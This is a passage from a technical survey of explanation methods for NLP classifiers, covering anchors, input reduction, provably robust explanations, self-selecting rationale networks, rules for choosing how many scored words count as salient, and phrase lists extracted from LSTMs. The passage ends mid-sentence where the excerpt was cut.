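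The result depends heavily on how the variants are generated. The method in the 2018 paper replaces words with others of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar vectors, so the variants are still fluent sentences. But *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) points out that, by default, the software Ribeiro and colleagues released has a one-half chance of replacing each word outside the rule with a stand-in for unknown words. The software also minimises the number of words in the rule, since calculating coverage can be slow.

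The choice between masking and replacing words could change the explanation of "the plot was not good". With masking, the rule "not" has a precision of 1 because the classifier labels the sentence negative whether "good" is visible or masked, so the anchor is "not". With replacement, some variants would read "the plot was not bad", which a good classifier would label positive. If it labeled more than one variant in twenty positive, the precision of "not" would fall below 0.95, and the anchor would have to include "good". Masking can't reveal that the effect of "not" depends on the word after it, because no variant has a different word there.

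Lopardo and colleagues analysed a version of the default method that tries every possible rule. This version never selects a word that the classifier ignores, but it can leave out a necessary word that occurs many times. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive only if it contains both "great" and "cheap", and a review contains "great" five times and "cheap" once. The chance of masking all five copies of "great" is 1 in 32, so the rule "cheap" has a precision of 0.97 and qualifies without "great".

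An anchor's guarantee is also weaker than its wording suggests. Its precision applies to variants of one sentence, and the rule ignores word order. "Bad, and not in a fun way" contains both "not" and "bad", but the method does not guarantee it a positive label. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that when a text is close to the boundary between two labels, almost any change flips the decision, so the anchor has to include nearly everything. Still, a rule is easy to apply, and in their user study people who saw anchors usually predicted a model's behaviour more precisely than people who saw LIME's weights.

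### When the remaining words make no sense

Some minimal inputs are believable reasons for a prediction, such as "grapefruit mango pineapple" for a high aroma rating, but many are not. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a procedure they call input reduction, repeatedly removing the least important word from a text for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. They estimated importance with gradient times input and kept several candidate reductions at each step to find the shortest possible result.

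Most of Feng and colleagues' experiments used tasks with two inputs, and they shortened only one of them. In one example, a reading-comprehension model received a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When the question was reduced to "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Reduced questions averaged 2.3 words. On SNLI, where a classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, the second sentence shrank to an average of 1.5 words. They report similar results for sentiment analysis.

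They also gave the inputs to crowd workers, who did much worse on the reduced versions. The last column below shows how they did after Feng and colleagues had retrained the models in the way described further on:

| People's accuracy (%) | Full input | Reduced input | Reduced input, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (F1) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
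| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| Questions about images | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

When the workers had to choose between a reduced input and one with the same number of words kept at random, they split almost evenly.

Feng and colleagues attribute this to the models, because training rewards confidence on ordinary texts but not uncertainty on fragments. When they gave 150 shortened SNLI sentences to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. A quirk of one network would not transfer so well, so the fragments probably contain cues that both networks learned from the same data. SNLI is known to contain such cues, since a classifier can often predict the label without the first sentence.

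The method is part of the problem too. Input reduction searches for the most extreme fragment that keeps the prediction, and a classifier has to give some answer to any input. It also doesn't check what the model predicts when the question is blank. If the answer about Tesla's experiments is the default for that paragraph, "did" doesn't explain the prediction. Carter and colleagues avoid this case by requiring that the model's score on the fully masked text fall below the threshold.

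Both sides have a point because they address different claims. The model does answer with high confidence when the question is only "did", which is a defect in any system whose users might type half a question. But this doesn't show that the model ignored the other words when it had the full question. Sufficiency describes what the classifier does with a fragment, which, as with prefixes, may differ from what it does with a whole text.

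The remedy that Feng and colleagues propose is to train the model to be unsure about fragments. They collected reduced versions $\tilde{x}$ of the training examples and continued training so as to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\bigl(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\bigr)$$

Here $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the correct answer, and $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when the model gives every answer the same probability. Training with this objective hardly changed accuracy on ordinary examples, but the average reduced question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The question about Tesla now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?" Training on randomly shortened inputs had no such effect. However, training with this objective produces a new classifier, as training on prefixes does.

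The problem also occurs in newer networks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, studied BERT, GPT and XLNet on tasks such as finding duplicate bug reports. BERT kept more than 90% of its performance when they masked 80% of the tokens. They call this "overinterpretation" and attribute it to accidental regularities in the data. However, they also trained the models on the masked texts and on sufficient input subsets. Good performance after such training shows that the fragments contain information about the label, but not that a model trained on full texts relies on them.

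### Explanations with a proof

Anchors test a sample of variants, so an untested one might still change the label. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, replace sampling with proof. They surround the vector of each word with a region of permitted changes. A set of words $E$ is a robust explanation if the label stays the same for every combination of permitted changes to the other words:

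$$\forall x' \in \mathcal{B}_E(x):\quad f(x') = f(x)$$

The set $\mathcal{B}_E(x)$ contains all versions of the text that keep the words in $E$ fixed and move the others anywhere within their regions. La Malfa and colleagues look for the robust explanation with the fewest words, or with the lowest total weight if some words are weighted more heavily than others. Any robust explanation, used as an anchor, has a precision of exactly 1 if the anchor's variants stay within the same regions.

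One of their two algorithms collects counterexamples. It proposes a set $E$ and passes it to a verifier, a program that either proves that the label can't change or returns a version of the text for which it does. Suppose the verifier changes the label by altering only "dull" and "slow". Every robust explanation must then contain at least one of those words, since otherwise the same change would still flip the label. The algorithm keeps proposing the smallest set that includes an altered word from every counterexample so far, until the verifier finds a proof. Counterexamples that alter few words narrow the search fastest, so La Malfa and colleagues generate batches of them with adversarial attacks, which look for small changes that flip the label.

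Proving a neural network's robustness even once is hard, and this search has to do it repeatedly. La Malfa and colleagues therefore worked with fully connected and convolutional networks and texts of at most 100 words.

The choice of regions also limits what the proof means. If the regions are too large, the only robust explanation is the entire text. This happened with the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" when each vector could move by just 0.1. A more meaningful region is the smallest box that contains the vectors of a word's $k$ nearest neighbours. But this box also contains many points that belong to no word, so the explanation may include words only to rule out inputs that no text could produce. La Malfa and colleagues also trained the word vectors on the sentiment task, which draws together words that indicate the same label. The neighbours of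 "good" would then be words like "great" rather than "bad", so a robust explanation of "the plot was not good" might leave out "good".

Unlike sampling, the method can detect a dependence on protected words, such as a director's name, and repair anchors that aren't robust. If no robust explanation exists without the protected words, some permitted change to them alone flips the label. To repair an anchor, the method adds the fewest words that make it robust. La Malfa and colleagues found that anchors often needed such repairs.

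*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete even with one fixed stand-in for the masked words, so no known algorithm avoids explosive growth in running time on the hardest cases. The problem is harder still if the label must stay the same under random or worst-case replacements. Even guaranteeing a set reasonably close to the smallest size is intractable in general, so practical methods may return sets that are larger than necessary.

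### Classifiers that select their own words

Another way to avoid the search is to build the selection into the classifier. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed the standard design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). It consists of two networks that train together. An extractor reads the whole text and decides which tokens to keep, and a predictor sees only those tokens and chooses the label. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, describe the usual training objective. Both networks try to minimise the predictor's error, and a penalty keeps the selection short and unbroken:

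$$\Omega = \lambda_1\left|\frac{1}{l}\sum_{t=1}^{l} m_t - s\right| + \lambda_2\sum_{t=2}^{l}|m_t - m_{t-1}|$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the extractor keeps token $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, $l$ is the text's length, and $s$ is the share of tokens to keep. The second term counts the switches between kept and dropped tokens, so it favours phrases over scattered words.

The predictor cannot use a token it never receives, which is a firmer guarantee than masking an ordinary classifier's input can give. The guarantee doesn't cover the extractor, which reads the whole text. In principle, the extractor could keep a comma in positive reviews and a full stop in negative ones, and the predictor would learn which mark goes with which label. The label would then depend on the whole text, but the explanation would show only a punctuation mark.

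Liu and colleagues study a more ordinary failure, in which the extractor finds part of the evidence and has little reason to look for the rest. Their example is a review that contains "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much". Either half reveals the label. Once the extractor has selected the first half $R_1$, adding the second half $R_2$ barely reduces the error. In terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another, the gain is

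$$I(Y; R_2 \mid R_1) = I(Y; R_1, R_2) - I(Y; R_1) \le I(Y; R_2)$$

where $Y$ is the label. The inequality holds whenever the two halves together are worth no more than the sum of their separate values. To see the effect in a trained predictor, Liu and colleagues took passages that people had marked as evidence and replaced some of the tokens with others from the same review. The predictor's error fell quickly until about 60% of the tokens were genuine, and then levelled off.

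Their remedy gives the extractor a different goal. The predictor first turns the selected tokens into a vector, and the extractor now tries to make this vector as long as possible. The idea comes from research on unfamiliar inputs: a trained network tends to produce long vectors for patterns it has learned and short ones for patterns it has not. The vector's length kept growing as the share of genuine tokens approached 100%, so the extractor always had a reason to continue. The table shows how well the selected tokens overlapped with those that people had marked, as F1 scores, for networks that kept about 15% of the text:

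| Reviews | Usual objective | Vector length | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer, aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotels, service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotels, cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

These scores measure plausibility. Stopping after "The food is very delicious" is correct if the goal is to find the fewest words that produce the same label. The new objective is useful for finding all the evidence, which Carter and colleagues try to do by continuing to search after they find the first subset.

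The two-network design can't explain a classifier already in use. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) train a separate network to produce masks for a frozen classifier, and test it on DNA sequences. The mask gives each token a value between 0 and 1 that scales its vector. The classifier identified an organism's phylum with 95.5% accuracy with these masks and 97.4% without them. When Berman and colleagues rounded the values to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to 52.6%. Many tokens that looked hidden had still passed on information, because their vectors were shortened but not zero. Highlighted text either marks a token or doesn't, as the rounded masks do, so readers would see a selection that does not preserve the classifier's accuracy.

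### Sufficient subset training

Bassan and colleagues train a single network to give both a label and a value between 0 and 1 for each token. The tokens with values of at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, every text goes through the network twice, first in full and then with the unselected tokens replaced. The network minimises

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

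The first term penalises wrong labels, the second penalises a change of label on the second pass, and the third adds up the token values to keep the selection small. One version of the network was trained with BERT's mask token in place of the unselected tokens, and another with random tokens.

The table compares these networks with anchors and sufficient input subsets for an ordinary BERT classifier. The last two columns give the share of texts that keep their label when only the selected words remain, which is what Bassan and colleagues mean by faithfulness:

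| Task and method | Seconds per text | Words selected | Same label, rest masked | Same label, rest random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, anchors | 22.4 | 1.1% | 39.6% | 89.1% |
| Film reviews, sufficient input subsets | 14.9 | 22.6% | 97.9% | 89.0% |
| Film reviews, trained with masks | 0.001 | 29.0% | 98.1% | |
| Film reviews, trained with random tokens | 0.001 | 49.7% | | 95.7% |
| SNLI, anchors | 94.8 | 10.0% | 40.2% | 35.2% |
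| SNLI, sufficient input subsets | 23.1 | 12.7% | 49.3% | 44.8% |
| SNLI, trained with masks | 0.001 | 39.0% | 95.9% | |
| SNLI, trained with random tokens | 0.001 | 53.7% | | 95.4% |

Training takes about twice as much computation as usual, and task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but the gain in speed is very large. The anchor search, by contrast, hit a ten-minute limit on a fifth of the film reviews.

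The gain in faithfulness is less clear. On film reviews, the backward search of Carter and colleagues nearly matched the trained network with fewer words. Its low score on SNLI is odd, because a sufficient input subset reaches its threshold by definition. The search and the test presumably differed in a setting such as the stand-in or the threshold. Anchors did badly when all other words were masked, partly because the anchor search leaves about half of those words in place and so never tests whether the anchor alone is enough.

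The rows also describe different classifiers. Bassan and colleagues trained their networks to keep the label when most of a text disappears, while the ordinary BERT had no such training. Unlike the predictor of Lei and colleagues, Bassan and colleagues' networks read the full text before choosing a label, so words outside the selection may have contributed to the label even though the selected words are enough to reproduce it. With random replacements, the selection is hardly brief, since it covers about half of the text.

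## How many of the scored words should count as salient?

A search for a sufficient set of words stops when those words alone reproduce the classifier's decision. Scoring methods such as LIME and integrated gradients instead give every word a score, so someone has to decide how many words to highlight.

Suppose that a classifier labels the review "This never once felt boring to me or my friends" positive, and that a scoring method returns these scores, which add up to 1:

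| This | never | once | felt | boring | to | me | or | my | friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The usual rules turn these ten numbers into quite different explanations:

| Rule | Words kept | Sum of their scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number: the top four | never, felt, boring, to | 0.74 |
| Fixed share: the top 20% of the words | never, boring | 0.53 |
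| Floor: every score of at least 0.10 | never, felt, boring | 0.65 |
| Cumulative share: 80% of the total score | never, felt, boring, to, my | 0.81 |
| Largest drop between neighbouring ranks | never, boring | 0.53 |
| Best run of three adjacent words | never once felt | 0.44 |

### When each rule misleads

A **fixed number** suits a collection in which every text has about the same number of deciding words. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) lists earlier studies that used numbers from 1 to 11. No single number could suit all the datasets that *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects for testing explanations, because their average text lengths range from 16 to 4,761 tokens. Five tokens would be almost a third of a typical text in one dataset and a thousandth in another. *Learning to Explain*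 (2026) sets the number for each dataset to the average number of words that people had marked: 3 for film reviews, 9 for hate speech and 15 for judgements of grammar. This makes the highlights as long as people expect, regardless of how many words the classifier used.

Selecting a **fixed share** of the words marks more of them as salient in longer texts, which makes sense only if longer texts also contain more evidence for the label. In an article of 4,761 tokens, 20% is about 950 tokens, even if a single sentence decided the label. The rule is still common. For example, *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) trains a network to select a share that the user sets in advance.

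A **floor** can select no words when none stands out, which is sometimes the right answer. But a fixed floor such as 0.10 works only if a score means the same thing in every text, and it usually doesn't. If the review were repeated four times and the scores still added up to 1, "never" would score about 0.08 each time and no word would pass. *IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation* (2026) avoids this by setting the floor 20% above an even share of the total score. In the review, an even share is 0.10, so the floor is 0.12. "Felt" scores exactly 0.12, so it counts only if a score may equal the floor. *IMEX* leaves the effect of changing the 20% to future work.

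A **cumulative share** returns few words when the scores are concentrated and many when they are spread out. Its weakness is that it can include a long tail of words with small scores, here "to" and "my". Negative scores are also a problem. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) suggests taking absolute values, but that mixes evidence for and against the label.

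The number of words can also change from run to run if the method involves random sampling, as LIME does. Let $\delta$ be the margin by which the selected words pass the required share and by which one word fewer would miss it, whichever is smaller. Conti and colleagues show that the count stays the same with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2 \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\delta^2}{2}$$

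where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the $i$-th highest score and $k$ is the number of words selected. In the review, five words reach 0.81 and four reach 0.74, so the margin is only 0.01. For 95% certainty, each score could have a standard deviation of no more than about 0.0007. This bound is very cautious, and the proof assumes that the scores vary independently, which is impossible if they always add up to 1. The instability is real, though. In experiments on tabular data with the 80% rule, repeated runs of LIME always selected the same set in at most 11 of 50 cases, and on one dataset in none.

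The **largest drop** is a good rule when the scores fall into two clear groups. In the review, the drop after "boring" is 0.10 and the drop after "never" is 0.09. If "boring" scored 0.21 instead of 0.22, the rule would return only "never". A less sensitive version looks for the bend in the whole curve of sorted scores. *WISH* (2026) uses it to select attention heads, the parts of a transformer that mix information between tokens, but it works for words as well:

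$$k^\star = \arg\max_i\left(1 - \frac{i-1}{n-1} - \frac{s_i - s_n}{s_1 - s_n}\right)$$

Here $s_1$ is the highest of the $n$ scores and $s_n$ is the lowest. For the review, the expression is 0.41 at three words and 0.40 at four, so the rule keeps three words, "never", "felt" and "boring", by a small margin.

Any cutoff between two close scores is fragile. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a test on ten copies of DistilBERT with slight random changes to their attention weights. The test compared the attention that neighbouring tokens received, and 88% of the 59 token pairs changed order in more than a tenth of the comparisons. These weight changes were much larger than those from ordinary fine-tuning, for which the corresponding figure was 14.5%.

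**Stopping once the decision is recovered** requires the classifier as well as the scores. This rule masks the whole text, then restores words from the highest score down until the original label returns. The result depends on the threshold and the stand-in for masked words, as it does in the searches for small sufficient sets. If the classifier labeled "never" positive by itself, the rule would stop there and leave out "boring", although the label of the full review might depend on both.

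### Adjacent or scattered words

Keeping only adjacent words makes an explanation easier to read, but a window of the wrong length can make it misleading. The three-word run with the highest total in the review, "never once felt" (0.44), omits the word with the second-highest score. The next best, "felt boring to" (0.43), reads like a complaint. A four-word window would return "never once felt boring", with a total of 0.66.

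A softer approach favours adjacent words without fixing a window. Brinner and Zarrieß (2023), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, look for a mask that keeps the label with few words, while the words left over should not reveal it. Each word's weight $w_i$ also spreads to its neighbours:

$$\lambda_j = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\, e^{-d(i,j)^2/\sigma_i}\Bigr)$$

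The value $\lambda_j$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of word $j$ to keep, and $d(i,j)$ is the distance between words $i$ and $j$. The method favors large values of $\sigma_i$, which spread the weight further, so a filler word such as "once" can get a high value because of the words around it.

Whether selecting adjacent words improves faithfulness depends on the test. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, compared scattered words with unbroken passages on four datasets. They scored each selection for comprehensiveness (how much the classifier's confidence drops without it) and sufficiency (how well confidence holds up with it alone). Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. On medical abstracts, the best scattered selections reached 0.80 for comprehensiveness and 0.43 for sufficiency, while the best unbroken ones reached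 0.55 and 0.85. A plausible reason is that removing scattered words damages several pieces of evidence at once, whereas an unbroken passage keeps the context that the classifier needs. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The choice between scattered and unbroken selections therefore depends on whether the explanation should show that the classifier relied on the selected words or that those words are enough to support its prediction.

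Adjacent tokens may not form a phrase either. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) adapted the method of Chrysostomou and Aletras to judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, requiring unbroken passages of at least five tokens. The adapted method returned fragments such as "agreement . 7 . on". In an assessment of plausibility only, a legal expert found that for nine of ten judgments the passages neither supported the outcome nor were enough to infer it.

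### Why lengths must match in a comparison

Longer explanations have an advantage on nearly every measure. Five words picked at random from the review would hold half of the total score on average, more than the 0.31 held by the highest-scoring word. Tests that run the classifier have the same bias. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores tended to rise with length for every scoring method, including random scores.

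Agreement between methods rises too. Kamp and colleagues measure it by taking each word that at least one method selected, finding the share of methods that selected it, and averaging those shares. For two methods, the result is 0.5 if they have no word in common and 1 if they select the same words. Two methods that each picked at random from the review's ten words would average 0.57 if they picked two words each and 0.68 if they picked five.

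Even when methods select the same number of words, which one does best may depend on that number. *TokenShapley* (2025), a method for tracing a language model's answer back to its source text, did about as well as its closest rival when both selected fewer than five candidates, and better when they selected five or more. It is therefore best to report results for a range of lengths. DeYoung and colleagues do this for agreement with human annotators by varying the score threshold across all its values and measuring the area under the precision–recall curve.

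When each method determined how many tokens to select, Namazov and colleagues found that the mask method of Brinner and Zarrieß beat the adapted method of Chrysostomou and Aletras on both sufficiency (0.61 against 0.28) and comprehensiveness (0.78 against 0.62). The order reversed when they removed the same share of tokens for each method and retrained the classifier. They report that the two methods had already selected similar amounts of text, about 520 and 570 tokens per judgment, so the retraining could have caused the reversal, rather than the equal length.

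Some properties of the scores can be measured without a cut-off. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) uses entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, to measure how concentrated the scores are, where $p_i$ is word $i$'s share of the total score. For the review, $H$ is 1.95, about the same as for seven equal scores. Highlighting only "never" and "boring" would hide how evenly the scores are spread.

### Choosing the length text by text

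Chrysostomou and Aletras choose the number of salient words separately for each text. They mask the top-scoring word, then the top two, and so on up to a limit, and keep the number that changes the classifier's output most. The same search can choose between scoring methods and between scattered and adjacent words. Checking the output at steps of 2% of the text, instead of after every additional word, made the search about seven times faster on long texts.

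They tested this with BERT and two related transformers. The average selection shrank from 20% of the text to about 16% on film reviews and news, from 20% to 15% on reading comprehension, and from 10% to 7% on medical abstracts. On the film reviews, which are short, the reduction is less than one word. Comprehensiveness improved for all six scoring methods on reading comprehension, but stayed level or fell on film reviews. The fall is odd, since the search could have kept the full length wherever that worked better.

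The gains are also weaker evidence than they look. The search picks the length at which masking the selected words changes the output most, and comprehensiveness measures almost the same thing. Sufficiency, which the search did not use, fell in most cases. When the search also chose the scoring method and adjacency, comprehensiveness on reading comprehension rose from 0.47 for the best fixed settings to 0.69, while sufficiency dropped from 0.12 to 0.06. Some of that drop comes from the shorter selections. Chrysostomou and Aletras also tried stopping the search as soon as further words made little difference, but on long texts this often ended it before it had found all the evidence.

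Kamp and colleagues use only the scores, keeping each word that scores higher than both its neighbours and higher than the text's average. In the review, this rule selects "never" and "boring" but skips "felt" because the adjacent "boring" scores higher. They applied six scoring methods to a DistilBERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The rule selected an average of 4.5 words with one method and 7.3 with integrated gradients, while people had marked about four.

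The flexible lengths did little to reduce disagreement. For gradient times input, agreement with the other methods rose by 0.10 compared with a fixed length of one word, by 0.02 compared with four words, and not at all compared with more than five. For integrated gradients, agreement rose by at most 0.04.

*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, casts doubt on even these gains. They shuffled each method's scores within a sentence and applied the same rule. Integrated gradients agreed with its own shuffled scores at 0.60, but with the other methods at only 0.58 to 0.59. It had selected so many words that some agreement was inevitable. Raising the threshold to the average of the positive scores cut the selections to three to five words, and every method then agreed more with the others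 than with its own shuffled scores.

The follow-up also compared grammatical phrases instead of words, counting a phrase as selected if it contained any selected word. Average agreement rose from 0.61 to 0.69. Some of the disagreement between words had been trivial. In phrases such as "the ships", one method usually picked the noun, while another often picked "the". But shuffled scores also agreed better on phrases, at 0.64 to 0.69, so most of the increase came from the task being easier.

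It isn't clear that methods should agree. Kamp and colleagues cautiously treat agreement as a sign of faithfulness, because an answer is more credible when independent methods produce it. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only between methods that measure the same quantity, and these six methods do not.

### Cut-offs chosen by eye

With so many rules available, a researcher can easily find the pattern they hoped for. Someone who wants to show that the classifier handles negation can take the top 20% of the review's words and present "never boring". Someone else who suspects a shortcut, such as treating personal stories as praise, can take the words that make up 80% of the total score and find "my" among them. Both would be reporting the classifier's scores correctly. Gupta and Schütze's choice of a first-crossing threshold for their "interpretable" patterns carries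 the same risk.

A stated criterion is better because other people can repeat the choice. For example, the purity thresholds for convolutional filters depend on the labels the network assigns. *ADAG* (2026), a system that generates descriptions of a language model's internal components, tests two highlighting rules with five settings each and keeps the combination whose descriptions get the best automatic score. The best of ten combinations will score a little too well on the examples used to choose it, so a fair evaluation would use new ones.

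The shuffling test can also check a rule for choosing salient words. If the rule produces equally convincing patterns from shuffled scores, the patterns come from the rule. In the review, "never" and "boring" would be the top two words in only one shuffle out of 45, but "my" would be on the 80% list in half of them.

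## Can phrases from many texts describe what a classifier looks for?

Rules for choosing salient words deal with one text at a time. Understanding how a classifier behaves in general requires phrases that push it towards the same class in many texts. Carter and colleagues looked for such phrases by clustering sufficient subsets. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, instead extracted a ranked list of phrases from an LSTM and used the list itself as a classifier. The list's accuracy roughly indicates how much the phrases capture.

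### One factor per word

After an LSTM has read the last word, number $T$, the raw score of class $k$ is

$$s_k = W_k\bigl(o_T \odot \tanh(c_T)\bigr)$$

where $c_T$ is the memory, $o_T$ is the output gate and $W_k$ holds the final layer's weights for that class. The memory starts at zero, so $\tanh(c_T)$ is the sum of the changes from each word to the next. Softmax works with $e^{s_k}$, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

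$$e^{s_k} = \prod_{j=1}^{T}\beta_{k,j}, \qquad \beta_{k,j} = \exp\Bigl(W_k\bigl(o_T \odot [\tanh(c_j) - \tanh(c_{j-1})]\bigr)\Bigr)$$

So each word has one factor per class. A factor above 1 raises the class's score, and a factor below 1 lowers it.

These factors ignore what happens to a word's contribution later in the text, when the forget gates may erase it. Murdoch and Szlam found that this made many irrelevant words look important. Their improved version follows each contribution to the end. Word $j$ adds $i_j \odot g_j$ to the memory (the input gate times the new content), and the forget gates of all later words shrink that amount:

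$$u_j = f_T \odot \dots \odot f_{j+1} \odot i_j \odot g_j, \qquad c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} u_j$$

The new factor has the same form as before, but it uses only what survives:

$$\gamma_{k,j} = \exp\Bigl(W_k\bigl(o_T \odot [\tanh(u_1 + \dots + u_j) - \tanh(u_1 + \dots + u_{j-1})]\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Suppose the memory is a single number and $W_k$ and $o_T$ are both 1. The word "funny" raises the memory from 0 to 2. The next word, "but", adds nothing and has a forget gate of 0.1, which reduces the memory to 0.2. The simple version gives "funny" a factor of 2.62 and "but" a factor of 0.46, while the improved version gives them 1.22 and 1. Both pairs multiply to 1.22. The improved factors show that little of "funny" is left at the end, but they no longer show that "but" removed it.

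Both versions also depend on reading order, because the tanh function flattens out. If the memory started empty, nothing faded, and two successive occurrences of "great" each added 1, the first would get a factor of 2.14 and the second only 1.22. A Shapley average over both orders would give them equal credit.

### From factors to a ranked list

Murdoch and Szlam turn the factors into a list of phrases of one to five words:

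1. **Collect candidates.** Keep every run of adjacent words in which each word has a factor above 1.1 for some class. This means that each word adds at least 0.095 to a raw score. Without this filter, there would be too many phrases to score.
2. **Score each candidate.** Multiply the factors of its words at every place where the phrase occurs, and average the products for each class. With two classes, the score for class 1 is
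$$S_1(p) = \frac{\text{average of } \prod_{j \in p}\beta_{1,j}}{\text{average of } \prod_{j \in p}\beta_{2,j}}, \qquad S_2(p) = \frac{1}{S_1(p)}$$
The phrase belongs to the class with the higher score, and that score determines its rank. The improved version puts $\gamma$ in place of $\beta$.
3. **Apply the list.** Search a new text for the top phrase, then for the next one, and so on. The first phrase found determines the label.

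The averages give a lot of weight to a few extreme cases. Suppose a phrase occurs once in each of five texts. Its product for "positive" is 10 in one text and 0.5 in the other four, and its products for "negative" are the reciprocals. The averages are 2.4 for "positive" and 1.62 for "negative", so the phrase counts as positive with a score of 1.48, though it counted towards "negative" in four of the five texts. Averaging the logarithms would make it a negative phrase. The score also ignores frequency, so a phrase that occurs once can outrank one that occurs a thousand times.

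Still, the phrases look sensible. For Yelp reviews, the positive phrases include "definitely come back again", "love love love this place" and "hidden gem", and the negative ones include "worst customer service ever" and "not worth the money". A second LSTM, trained on sentences from film reviews, produced "riveting documentary" and "well worth your time" for positive reviews and "pretentious mess", "fart jokes" and "never catches fire" for negative ones.

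The third task, WikiMovies, has more than 100,000 questions about films, with Wikipedia articles that contain the answers. The LSTM reads an article together with a summary of the question and decides for each name or other entity whether it is the answer. Murdoch and Szlam kept only phrases that end at the entity and added a placeholder that matches any entity, so "written by" followed by the placeholder finds a film's writer. But for questions about a film's language, most of the top patterns were just languages, such as "icelandic", "finnish" and "zulu", so that part of the list works as a dictionary of possible answers.

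### How accurate are the lists?

Murdoch and Szlam compared lists based on both kinds of factor with a list based on gradients:

| Accuracy (%) | Yelp reviews | Film-review sentences | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| List from improved factors | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| List from simple factors | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| List from gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

They write that the improved factors do as well as or better than the simple ones, but on the film reviews the simple factors did better by 1.2 points, or about 22 of the 1,821 test sentences, which is few enough to be chance. The forget gates also have less time to erase information in a single sentence than in a Yelp review, which averages 160 words. On WikiMovies, the improved factors helped most with questions about genre, where their list reached 65%, compared with 42% for the simple factors and 21%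 for gradients.

The lists make mistakes because they ignore context. Murdoch and Szlam print several film reviews that the LSTM labelled correctly and the list did not. "Still, it gets the job done — a sleepy afternoon rental" is negative, but the list labelled it positive because of "gets the job done". The list made the same mistake with a review in which the writer says the film's subject "is a great" one and then complains that Hollywood wasted it. It also labelled a positive review negative because of the word "mess", although the full phrase was "big, gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess".

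Some of this loss occurs because the list uses only the first matching phrase, while the LSTM multiplies the factors of all the words. In the list, "gorgeous" and "mind-blowing" therefore cannot outweigh "mess". Multiplying the scores of all the matching phrases might correct the label for that review. It would not help where a phrase has an unusual effect in a particular sentence, because the list contains only the phrase's average effect.

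Stopping at the first match gives one answer, but it also hides conflicts between phrases, because a reader who sees only the winning phrase won't know that others supported a different class. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*, study a method for tabular data that builds a set of rules from explanations of single decisions. Rules for different classes can match the same input, and they reduce this ambiguity by removing rules that contribute little. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) reduce a large set of local surrogates, like those LIME fits, to a few simple models that together describe the classifier. This approach doesn't rank rules, and it would allow a phrase to have different effects in different kinds of text.

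### Accuracy and fidelity

All the figures in the table measure accuracy, the share of texts that get the true label. Fidelity, the share of texts on which a list and the LSTM give the same label, right or wrong, would measure how well the list describes the LSTM. Murdoch and Szlam do not report fidelity, although they could have computed it just by comparing each list's predictions with the LSTM's.

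The accuracies do set limits on it. In a two-class task, two classifiers agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $a$ and $b$, and both are right on a share $q$ of the texts, then

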